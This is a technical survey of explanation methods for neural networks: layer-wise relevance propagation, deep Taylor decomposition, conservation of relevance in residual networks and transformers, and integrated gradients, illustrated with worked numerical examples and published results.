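In a network of ReLUs, the basic rule gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value multiplied by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. According to *When Explanations Lie*, several groups showed this from 2016 on. The proof goes backward through the layers and assumes that Rⱼ = xⱼgⱼ in some layer, where gⱼ is the derivative of f with respect to the activation xⱼ. This assumption holds at the output, where the derivative is 1 and the relevance is f(x).

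If unit j is on, its activation equals zⱼ. The message to input i is then

(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ.

If unit j is off, its activation and relevance are zero, so it sends nothing. Adding the messages gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, where the sum runs over the units that are on. By the chain rule, that sum is gᵢ. So Rᵢ = xᵢgᵢ in the layer below as well, and the same step repeats down to the pixels. The result also holds for max-pooling if all the relevance goes to the largest input, since the gradient goes there too. In the two-pixel network, the gradient (2, −2) times the input (3, 1) is indeed (6, −2).

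Without biases, the scores xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ sum to f(x), because multiplying every pixel by 1.1 also multiplies the output by 1.1. When the denominators include biases, the basic rule still equals gradient times input, but the sum differs from f(x) by the relevance assigned to the biases, which can be positive or negative.

This result conflicts with the original argument for LRP. Bach and colleagues dismissed derivatives at the image itself as not useful for their aim, partly because they saw no direct relationship between f(x) and its derivative there. In a ReLU network without biases, the two are directly related, and the basic LRP rule computes that relationship. Their worry about small denominators also doesn't apply when every layer uses the basic rule, because the ratio Rⱼ/zⱼ for an active unit equals the derivative of f with respect to that unit.

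The basic rule also has the same faults as the gradient. A pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, however strongly the output depends on it. In deep networks, the derivatives vary erratically between similar images, which is called gradient shattering. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the basic and epsilon rules work well in shallow networks but give overly complicated maps in deep ones. This is a major reason people turned to the other rules.

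### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely for being plausible and conserving relevance. Montavon and colleagues looked for a derivation, and started from a Taylor expansion around a root point x̃, an input for which the output is zero:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one pixel. For a picture of a building, a good root point would be the same picture with the building blurred out. But finding the nearest root of a whole network is slow and may fail, and the expansion usually leaves a remainder. Montavon and colleagues add that in large networks the nearest root often looks identical to the image, so a person cannot interpret the difference x − x̃.

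Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. Take a hidden unit whose relevance equals its activation, R = ReLU(w · x + b), and suppose it is on. Start at x and move in some direction v until the unit reaches zero. Expanding the unit around that point gives input i the relevance

wᵢvᵢ / (w · v) × R.

The direction thus determines the rule. Moving along the weights leads to the nearest root and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value, gives the positive-only rule. Shrinking all inputs together takes a unit without bias to its root at the origin, which gives the basic rule.

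For ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), which has relevance 5, the three choices look like this:

| Rule | Root point | Relevance passed to (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | (1, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Positive-only | (0.5, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Basic | (0, 0) | (6, −1) |

Montavon and colleagues proved that the squared-weights rule is consistent for networks that add up one layer of ReLU units with no positive biases. The positive-only rule is also consistent for these networks if the inputs are non-negative. They trained such a network, with 400 hidden units, on pairs of handwritten digits. Its target output was 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. With deep Taylor decomposition, the pixel scores summed to the output, as the proofs predict. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large part of the total.

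Deeper networks require a further assumption because a neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it as well as on its own activation. The usual assumption is that the relevance equals the activation times a positive constant, in which case the same rules apply.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this derivation doesn't support the rules. They first object that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point and the image lie in the same linear region, meaning that no unit switches on or off between them. They prove that expanding layer by layer can't enlarge the permitted region, and the rules don't ensure that the roots stay inside it. To check, they computed root points for 1,000 inputs to a random network with three layers of ten units. Many of the roots had a different gradient from the input, so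 they lay in a different region.

The two-pixel network has the same problem. The unit ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) is on at both (1, 2) and (0.5, 1), so the gradient there is (0, 2) instead of (2, −2), if we count ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) as still on at its threshold. This is fairly harmless with only one hidden layer, because ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) alone is linear all the way to its root. It is more serious in deeper networks, where the factor that multiplies a neuron's activation depends on which units above it are on. That factor may change on the way to the root, and then the assumption that it is constant fails.

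A more damaging objection is that the relevance each input receives depends on which root is chosen. Every point (t, 2t) is a root of ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and choosing it assigns 6 − 2t to x₁ and 2t − 1 to x₂, which always sum to 5. At t = 3 all the relevance goes to x₂, although x₂ lowers the unit's activation. Montavon and colleagues ask for a root that is close to the input and within the range of allowed values. But in this example the positive-only rule uses (0.5, 1), even though (1, 2) is closer to the input (3, 1) and equally allowed if pixel values only have to be non-negative.

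Sixt and Landgraf prove two results about this freedom in deep networks. If the roots don't move when the layer's input changes slightly, the map is essentially the gradient times x − x̃, so the construction adds little to gradient times input. If the roots do move, their own derivatives enter the formula and can shift relevance arbitrarily. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. This matters less in practice for the published rules, which are fixed and give reproducible maps, but users can't cite the theory as a reason to trust one rule over another.

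### Why the later layers stop mattering

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf prove that the positive-only rule's maps lose their dependence on the last layers as the network gets deeper. This is a more serious problem than the rule's weak justification. The cause is the rank-one convergence already seen in deconvolution. The proof applies fully to the positive-only rule when the layers are suitably connected, because the rule has no negative fractions.

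To see how this happens, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second passes on 30% and 70%. After ten such layers, one unit of relevance is split (0.6004, 0.3996) if it started on the first neuron and (0.5994, 0.4006) if it started on the second. Each layer brings the two results closer together, and because none of the percentages is negative, later layers cannot separate them again.

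The proof uses the same idea in more dimensions. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying the matrix by another non-negative matrix gives columns that are non-negative mixtures of the old ones, so they lie inside that cone. With repeated multiplication, the cone shrinks to a single direction, and every starting vector then gives the same pattern, up to a factor. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions mix only nearby positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower, and with 1 by 1 filters it happens only within each position.

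Conservation holds throughout. In the example both results sum to 1, and in a real network the map for each class still sums to that class's score. Eventually the last layers affect only this total, and rescaling the map for display removes that effect too.

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, propagated them back to the early layers, and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of the resulting vectors. They used 200 images for each of three networks. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors have become the same pattern.

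- For nearly all the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. These included the positive-only rule and deep Taylor decomposition. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from data which part of a layer's input is signal, converged too.
- The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, despite its negative fractions. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were rather noisy.
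- The basic rule did not converge, as one would expect from its equivalence to gradient times input. Neither did DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input.

DeepLIFT avoids convergence because positive and negative relevance feed into each other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Depth alone doesn't explain convergence, since the positive-only rule reached a median similarity above 0.999999 in a network of only six layers.

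The same split appeared when they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The converging methods produced almost identical maps for the two. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who work on LRP themselves, likewise found that uniform use of the alpha-beta rule highlighted the same areas of a photograph whether the map was for the cat or the dog in it.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the failure because most ImageNet pictures show objects of one class, so nobody had to ask for a second explanation. They also say the failure may do no harm in some applications. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local low-level features may be enough to predict the diagnosis, and there is little conflicting evidence that could be mixed up in a map. Whether the failure is harmless depends on the data, so a user would have to establish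 this for each application.

### Composite rules and other replies

The main remedy from LRP's developers is to use different rules in different parts of the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a composite of rules that had become common practice. The fully connected layers near the output use the basic rule or the epsilon rule with a small ε, which keeps the maps for different classes distinct. The convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule, which avoids gradient noise. The lowest layer often uses a flat rule that divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. The composite maps did separate the two animals in the photograph of the cat and the dog. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also tested composites on ImageNet and Pascal VOC, two collections of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, and report better localisation and class discrimination than with a single rule.

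Sixt and colleagues accept that the composite maps respond to the class in VGG-16, but they find the response coarse. The basic rule sets how much relevance each location in the last convolutional layer receives. Below that layer, the alpha-beta rule still converges and produces a nearly fixed pattern around each location. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer is an 8 by 8 grid, the class can brighten or darken 64 patches of the map but can't change the detail inside them. Composite rules did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50, because it has only one fully connected layer and its last convolutional layers have small grids that a few filters cover entirely.

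This account of what composite rules achieve seems fair. A composite map can show whether the network responded to the cat or the dog, but the fine lines within the cat are much less informative about why the network predicted that class.

Another remedy subtracts the map for the other classes from the map for the class in question. This makes the difference between classes visible, but only by enlarging the small difference that remains after convergence. Sixt and colleagues don't consider it a solution, though it may be good enough where the remaining difference is larger.

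As Sixt and Landgraf report, Arras and colleagues replied with evidence for the existing positive-only rule. They tested it on questions about artificial scenes of simple objects, where they knew which object each question concerned. The rule highlighted the right objects particularly well, and Arras and colleagues suggested that convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps looked the same when computed for a wrong answer instead of the correct one, but the highlighted region moved when the question changed. They traced this to the network's design, which attaches an encoding of the question to the image features halfway through. Training aligns the two, so the relevant objects already stand out before the last layers. The maps therefore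 find the object that the question is about, but they would look no different if someone altered the final layer to answer "sphere" instead of "cube". The finding by Arras and colleagues is good evidence for using the rule to locate objects in such networks, but it is no evidence that the rule explains the answer.

### Backward rules as games

*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) gives the gradient and the alpha-beta rules a common mathematical form. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who showed that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game. The game begins at the output and moves backward one layer per round, and the input values are the payoffs at the end.

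*Playing the Network Backward* adapts the game to keep positive and negative influence separate. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. When both play optimally, they stop at neurons that are off. A connection with a positive weight leaves the turn with the same player, and one with a negative weight passes it to the opponent. A pixel's score is the total weight of the paths that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's.

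In this version, called the Stopping Game, the score equals the gradient. In the two-pixel network at (3, 1), one path leads to x₁ through ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and has weight 1 × 2 = 2. Two paths lead to x₂, each with weight 1. Each crosses one negative connection, so both arrive on the opponent's turn. The third unit is off, so it ends every path that reaches it. The scores are therefore (2, −2).

A second version, the Routing Game, lets the players choose which input to move to. An entropy term in the payoff rewards them for spreading their choices across several inputs instead of always taking the best one. At one strength of this term, the probabilities of their choices match the fractions in the alpha-beta rule. The score, multiplied by f(x), is then the LRP map, for every allowed α and β. Biases and ε appear as places where a path ends before it reaches a pixel, so the game loses relevance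 exactly where Bach and colleagues found that LRP loses it.

This closes a gap, since deep Taylor decomposition derives just the positive-only member of the alpha-beta family. It also lets one compare backward passes without relying on their maps. The distance between two distributions of paths separated a trained network from one with randomised weights in cases where their pixel maps looked alike. This fits the rank-one result. The paths through the last layers can differ greatly between two networks, and the difference disappears only when one sums the paths that end at each pixel.

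The games don't determine which rule to use. The gradient is an equilibrium of one game, and the alpha-beta maps are equilibria of another, for which the user still has to set α and β. At (3, 1) the Routing Game reproduces both (4, 0) and (16, −16), and its mathematics gives no basis for choosing between them.

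## Keeping the sum exact in residual networks and transformers

The basic LRP rule conserves relevance, up to biases, because it divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to a weighted sum. Most newer image classifiers are built on residual networks or transformers, which contain steps that are not weighted sums. The ordinary backward pass can lose or create relevance at those steps.

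At any step, the gradient-times-input scores of the inputs add up to the rate at which the network's output grows when all those inputs grow in proportion. In a ReLU layer without biases, raising every input by 1% raises the layer's output by 1%, so the total is preserved. If a step multiplies two factors that both depend on the input in this way, the same 1% increase raises the product by about 2%, so the total doubles. If a step divides its inputs by their own spread, its output doesn't change, so the total drops to zero.

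### Skip connections

A residual network consists of blocks that add their input to their result, y = x + F(x). Addition passes the scaling test, so gradient times input conserves relevance here. Software that applies LRP rules layer by layer, however, has to decide how much of y's relevance goes to each branch. Giving the full amount to both would double the total at every block, which means 16 times in ResNet-50.

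*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki et al., 2024) divides the relevance at the point where the branches meet, either equally or in a ratio set by the branches' values. If the skip connection carries 1, the block adds 3, and their sum y has relevance 4, the equal split gives (2, 2) and the ratio gives (1, 3). Both preserve the relevance of y. The basic rule also gives (1, 3), but it produces very large relevances of opposite sign when the branches nearly cancel. If the skip connection carries 3 and the block adds −2.9, they receive 30 and −29 times the relevance of y. An equal split avoids this but doesn't reflect which branch contributed more.

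Otsuki and colleagues compared their sums with the predicted probability instead of the logit on 100 ImageNet photographs. A later quantisation step changes the values in the map, so the guarantee applies only to the scores before that step.

### Normalisation

Transformers normalise their activations repeatedly. Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that gradient times input then gives

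Σ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σ R(yᵢ),

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, one part in 100,000 of the relevance survives.

Suppose the inputs to a LayerNorm are (3, 1), the pixel values from the two-pixel network. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so with ε = 0 the normalised values are (y₁, y₂) = (1, −1). If the output is f = 3y₁ − y₂ = 4, the relevances of y₁ and y₂ are 3 and 1.

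| Treatment of LayerNorm | Relevance of (x₁, x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Standard deviation held at 1 | (6, −2) | 4 |
| Relevance copied to the same position | (3, 1) | 4 |

The first row is zero because the larger of two inputs always normalises to 1 and the smaller to −1, so small changes to the inputs don't affect the output. With three or more inputs, the individual scores usually aren't zero, but they still sum to zero when ε = 0.

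The second row shows the fix that Ali and colleagues propose, which is to compute the standard deviation in the forward pass and treat it as a constant in the backward pass. The layer is then linear, y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 and y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/2, and the output becomes 2x₁ − 2x₂. Gradient times input now preserves all the relevance that reached the layer. In code, this only requires a call that stops the gradient at the denominator.

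Holding the standard deviation fixed restores the sum but makes the linear version wrong about the effect of changing x₁. If x₁ rises from 3 to 4, the real output stays at 4, whereas the linear version predicts 6. The gradient had the opposite problem, since it was right about this effect but wrong as a share of the output. The third row also conserves the total, yet it gives x₂ a positive score instead of a negative one, so conservation doesn't determine the map here any more than it did in ReLU networks.

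### Attention weights: fixed or explained

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. An attention head lets tokens exchange information. It treats each token as a query and computes a match score between the query and every token the query may read from. A softmax turns these scores into weights pᵢ, and the head outputs the weighted average Σ pᵢxᵢ of the tokens xᵢ. (A linear layer normally transforms the tokens before averaging, but this doesn't matter here.) The tokens therefore affect the output in two ways, through the values being averaged and through the weights.

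For gradient times input, Ali and colleagues show that the total relevance of the head's inputs exceeds that of its outputs by

2 · Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ,

where j runs over the outputs and Covⱼ is the covariance between match scores q and token values x under the j-th set of weights. The factor of 2 appears because a match score is itself a product of two tokens. The excess can be negative, in which case relevance disappears.

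Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and their match scores with a query are 1.65 and 0.55. The softmax weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the head outputs 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, which is the output to explain.

| Method | Token with value 3 | Token with value 1 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.87 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 3.32 |
| Weights held fixed | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.50 |
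| AttnLRP | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.46 |

With gradient times input, the relevance scores add up to a third more than the relevance being distributed. Ali and colleagues restore the exact sum by holding the attention weights fixed, as they do the standard deviation in LayerNorm. The query then receives no relevance, although it helped determine which token the head would read. *Playing the Network Backward* also holds the weights fixed, and describes such a map as explaining the network conditional on the attention pattern that actually occurred.

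Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to explain the attention pattern too. Their method splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so in the example 1.25 goes to the token values and 1.25 to the weights. It then propagates the weights' share through the softmax with a rule based on a Taylor expansion:

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σⱼ R(pⱼ)).

Only 0.21 of the 1.25 reaches the match scores. The rule assigns the remaining 1.04 to a bias term that belongs to no token.

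Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. A softmax outputs 1/N for each token even when all N match scores are zero, which they compare to a built-in bias. They count relevance assigned to a bias as preserved because Bach and colleagues allowed biases to be treated as extra neurons. Achtibat and colleagues also report that most rules forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can become numerically unstable.

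Their argument is reasonable but incomplete. With zero match scores, the head in the example would output the plain average of 2, so the match scores account for only 0.5 of the 2.5, and giving them half of the output would overstate their effect. However, the bias term also contains the error of the Taylor approximation, which nobody would call a contribution. The user also sees attribution scores that sum to 1.46 for an output of 2.5, and the map doesn't show where the rest went. Achtibat and colleagues report that their maps are more faithful than those of earlier methods in their own comparisons on language models and vision transformers. That may well be right, but it supports the ranking of the attribution scores, not reading them as shares of the output.

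The layers between attention steps can also break the sum. Many transformers replace the ReLU with the GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability Φ(z) that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = 1 the GELU returns 0.84, but gradient times input gives 1.08. At z = −1 it returns −0.16, but gradient times input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. Holding Φ(z) fixed when taking the gradient corrects both values. This step is easy to overlook, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of the rules by Ali and colleagues applied them only inside the attention blocks.

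### Positional embeddings

An attention head treats tokens as an unordered set, so a transformer needs extra information about each patch's position. Some models add a position vector to each patch's token at the input. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that earlier LRP methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore the relevance of these vectors. For example, suppose the patch contributes 3 to an entry of the token, the position vector contributes 1, and the entry has relevance 4. A map that reports only the patch's share loses a quarter of that relevance. Their rule divides relevance in proportion to the two contributions and keeps both parts.

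Other models use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. A key is the version of a token that the head compares with the query. Position then affects only the match scores, so it gets no relevance if the attention weights are fixed. Bakish and colleagues therefore build on AttnLRP. They give each layer's rotation half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key, and collect this relevance separately for each layer. They prove that this rule also conserves relevance, but the softmax rule applied before it has already assigned some relevance to its bias term.

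The final map doesn't preserve the total in any case, because each token's score is the sum of only the positive parts of its patch and position relevance. Contributions of 5 and −1 give 5 instead of 4. A learned position vector is also the same for every image, much like a bias, so crediting it to the patch at that position is a convention, though perhaps a useful one when the task depends on position.

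### HiLRP: four rules for many architectures

Newer hierarchical vision transformers, which reduce the resolution in stages, change these operations in ways that earlier LRP methods did not cover. Swin limits attention to local windows and shifts them between layers. PVT shrinks the grid of tokens that each query attends to. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear product that takes less compute, and MaxViT alternates between local and global attention.

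Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, a preprint from September 2026, argue that such networks differ mainly in how they arrange four types of operation:

| Operation | Examples | Backward rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, convolutions | Gamma rule |
| Bilinear mixing | Attention weights times values | Hold one factor fixed and send all relevance through the other |
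| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, LayerNorm | Hold the denominator or gate fixed |
| Reindexing | Splitting into windows, shifting, concatenation | Copy relevance to the original position |

Linear maps preserve total relevance by the argument that Bach and colleagues made for single neurons. Bilinear and normalisation steps also preserve it, because they become linear once the rule fixes one factor. Reindexing preserves it because each output comes from a single input, which receives all of that output's relevance. Any sequence of these steps therefore preserves the total, apart from what biases and stabilisers absorb.

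The more substantial claim is that four types are enough. Patch merging, in which Swin combines each 2 by 2 group of tokens into one, is a concatenation followed by a linear map, and so is PVT's grid reduction. But some networks need more. State-space models, which mix tokens through a recurrence, would need a fifth rule. MobileViT-v2 normalises over the whole image at once, and when Nishankar and colleagues held the image-wide mean fixed, localisation got worse and conservation didn't improve.

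The algebra was checked in a reference implementation with 64-bit numbers. The error for patch merging was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of such numbers, and seven kinds of attention conserved relevance to within 10⁻¹¹. These checks show that the rules behave as proved, but they don't measure how much relevance reaches the pixels in a trained network.

Nishankar and colleagues ran each pretrained network on 100 images. They compared HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP that uses ordinary gradients wherever no published rule exists. The table shows the sum of the pixel scores divided by the logit, so a value of 1 means the sum is exact. The pointing score is the fraction of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

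| Network | Naive pointing score | Naive sum | HiLRP pointing score | HiLRP sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

HiLRP's developers made these measurements and also built the naive version, so the comparison may favour HiLRP. The zeros are still credible because the theorem by Ali and colleagues predicts them whenever a normalisation layer's rule is not applied, and the LayerNorm example above shows the same collapse. It also follows that applying the gradient-stopping trick from 2022 to every such layer should prevent much of the damage without the rest of HiLRP.

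Despite HiLRP's proof, its sums fall short of the logit by 23% to 87%. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that conservation is exact only for tokens, and attribute the deviation at the pixels to the gamma rule in the patch embedding (the layer that turns patches into tokens) and in the early convolutions. They describe the sums as between one sixth and four fifths of the logit, but their lowest value, 0.13, is closer to one eighth.

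The HiLRP paper also applies its standard unevenly. In an ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, against 0.82 with fixed attention weights. The paper concludes that the AttnLRP map is a heuristic and not a decomposition of the logit, even though the AttnLRP map located objects better on a standard vision transformer. By that standard, HiLRP's maps for EfficientViT-B1 and MaxViT-S are not decompositions either. The defensible claim is that HiLRP keeps the total relevance from vanishing or exploding in these five networks, and that the paper measures and reports the remaining losses.

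The total can also depend on the parameter γ. For Swin and PVT, Nishankar and colleagues found that conservation held for every value of γ they tried, so γ affects only the look of the map in those models. For EfficientViT-B2, the total inflated sharply as γ approached zero. Another method, DynamicLRP, described in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), is meant to cover new architectures without sorting their modules into types. It follows the graph of elementary operations that the software records in the forward pass, and normally waits until a node has received all its relevance before passing it on.

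### Why the sum has to be measured

The naive map for Swin-B contained 3.08 times as much relevance as it should have, but its pointing score was still slightly better than HiLRP's. This is unsurprising, because scaling a map doesn't move its highest pixel. A map that sums to zero also has a highest pixel, unless every score is zero. Rescaling a map for display hides both an inflated sum and a zero sum.

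Bad propagation sometimes makes the attribution map worse. In *Playing the Network Backward*, using the ordinary gradient throughout the attention block lowered a localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624 on a standard vision transformer. But the Swin-B result shows that a good map doesn't guarantee that the attributions sum to the network's output.

Ordinary programming details can cause these faults. Nishankar and colleagues used timm, a library of pretrained image models, in which some normalisation layers have their own forward code and so bypass a rule attached to the general class. The program runs without an error but returns a map whose deeper layers have zero total relevance. The team therefore added an audit that stops the program if any such layer runs without its rule. Cosine similarity, for example between an image and a caption, causes the same problem when it is the output to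 explain, because it also divides by the length of its inputs.

Checking the sum takes very little computation, since one backward pass supplies the relevance at every layer. If each layer's total is divided by f(x), the point where the ratio departs from 1 shows which step to inspect. A ratio near 1 does not prove that the map is good, as the positive-only rule showed.

### Relevance patching in language models

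Researchers also use these rules to find which internal components of a language model produce a given behaviour. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and records the change in output, but this is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with the relevance per unit of activation that LRP assigns, using the fixed-weight and fixed-normalisation rules. The paper tests this on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP, though the gains for attention outputs were smaller. These figures come from the method's developers, but they compare relevance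 with actual changes in the output, which a conservation check doesn't do. Correlation ignores scale, however, so even a value of 0.956 doesn't show whether the estimated changes are the right size.

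## Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values: sums relative to a baseline

LRP needs a suitable rule for every kind of layer, and its scores may not add up to the output if a rule is missing. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, need only the ordinary gradient of the whole network. Their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between a baseline x′ and the image x, so the user has to choose a baseline. DeepLIFT and Shapley values divide up the same difference, often in different proportions.

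### Integrated gradients and completeness

The method moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the input is x′ + t(x − x′). With a black baseline this is just a darkened copy of the image. The score of a pixel is its total change multiplied by the average of its partial derivative along the line:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

To prove completeness, let g(t) be the output after the fraction t, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

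g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)).

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0). The right side becomes the sum of the scores, so

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

In the two-pixel network, the line from the black image to (3, 1) consists of the points (3t, t). No hidden unit turns on or off along this line, so the gradient is (2, −2) throughout and the scores are (3 × 2, 1 × −2) = (6, −2), the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases if the baseline is black, because scaling the image toward black turns no unit on or off. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a class of networks with a closed formula for the scores, which needs one forward and one backward pass instead of an integral.

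The proof needs slightly stronger assumptions than those of Sundararajan and colleagues, who required the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that the Cantor staircase meets this condition but breaks the theorem, because it climbs from 0 to 1 while its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness when f has a bounded rate of change, as common networks do, and is differentiable at almost every point of the line itself.

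That last condition fails for the image (2, 1), because the line from black runs along the threshold of the unit ReLU(2x₂ − x₁), where the derivative doesn't exist. Software that sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 returns (4, −2), and software that sets it to 1 returns (0, 2). Both maps sum to the correct output of 2.

Images rarely fall exactly on the threshold, but those close to it have a related problem. The map is (4.2, −2) at (2.1, 1) and (0, 2) at (1.9, 1), although the output is nearly the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) confirms that integrated gradients can be this sensitive in networks with ReLUs or max-pooling, and proves a bound on the sensitivity for networks whose gradient changes smoothly.

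Sundararajan and colleagues summed attributions in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the network's score, and all other pairs for −3%. The attributions also revealed a design fault in a related network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

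### The other axioms

Completeness alone permits the top-left-pixel map, so Sundararajan and colleagues combined it with further axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and have different outputs, that pixel must get a nonzero score. A companion axiom, usually called dummy, requires a score of zero for any pixel that f doesn't depend on.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same map.
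- **Linearity.** The map for a·f + b·g must be a times the map for f plus b times the map for g.
- **Symmetry.** Suppose that swapping two pixels never changes f, and that the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. They must then get equal scores.

Integrated gradients satisfy all of these. The gradient depends only on the function and is linear in it, and integration preserves both properties. If a pixel does not affect f, its derivative is zero everywhere. Two symmetric pixels with the same start and end values have equal values along the whole line, so their derivatives are equal too.

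The plain gradient fails sensitivity because the saturated function from the first section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, so x gets no attribution. Integrated gradients average the derivative from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in f.

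Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also fail sensitivity. For the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), both methods always give x₂ a score of zero, but when x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this inference also requires every unchanged pixel to score zero, which the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ guarantees for integrated gradients. The top-left-pixel map lacks this guarantee, so if only some other pixel changes, the map is still complete but scores the changed pixel zero.

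### What the sum check can detect

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and increasing m if the two are not close.

This check is necessary for the two-pixel network when the baseline is (0, 1), where the output is 3. Only x₁ changes between the baseline and the input (3, 1), so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ must score the full change in output, 4 − 3 = 1. But the derivative for x₁ varies along the path. It is −2 until x₁ reaches 0.5, 0 from there until x₁ reaches 2, and 2 after that.

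| Number of points | Score of x₁ | Gap to the correct 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

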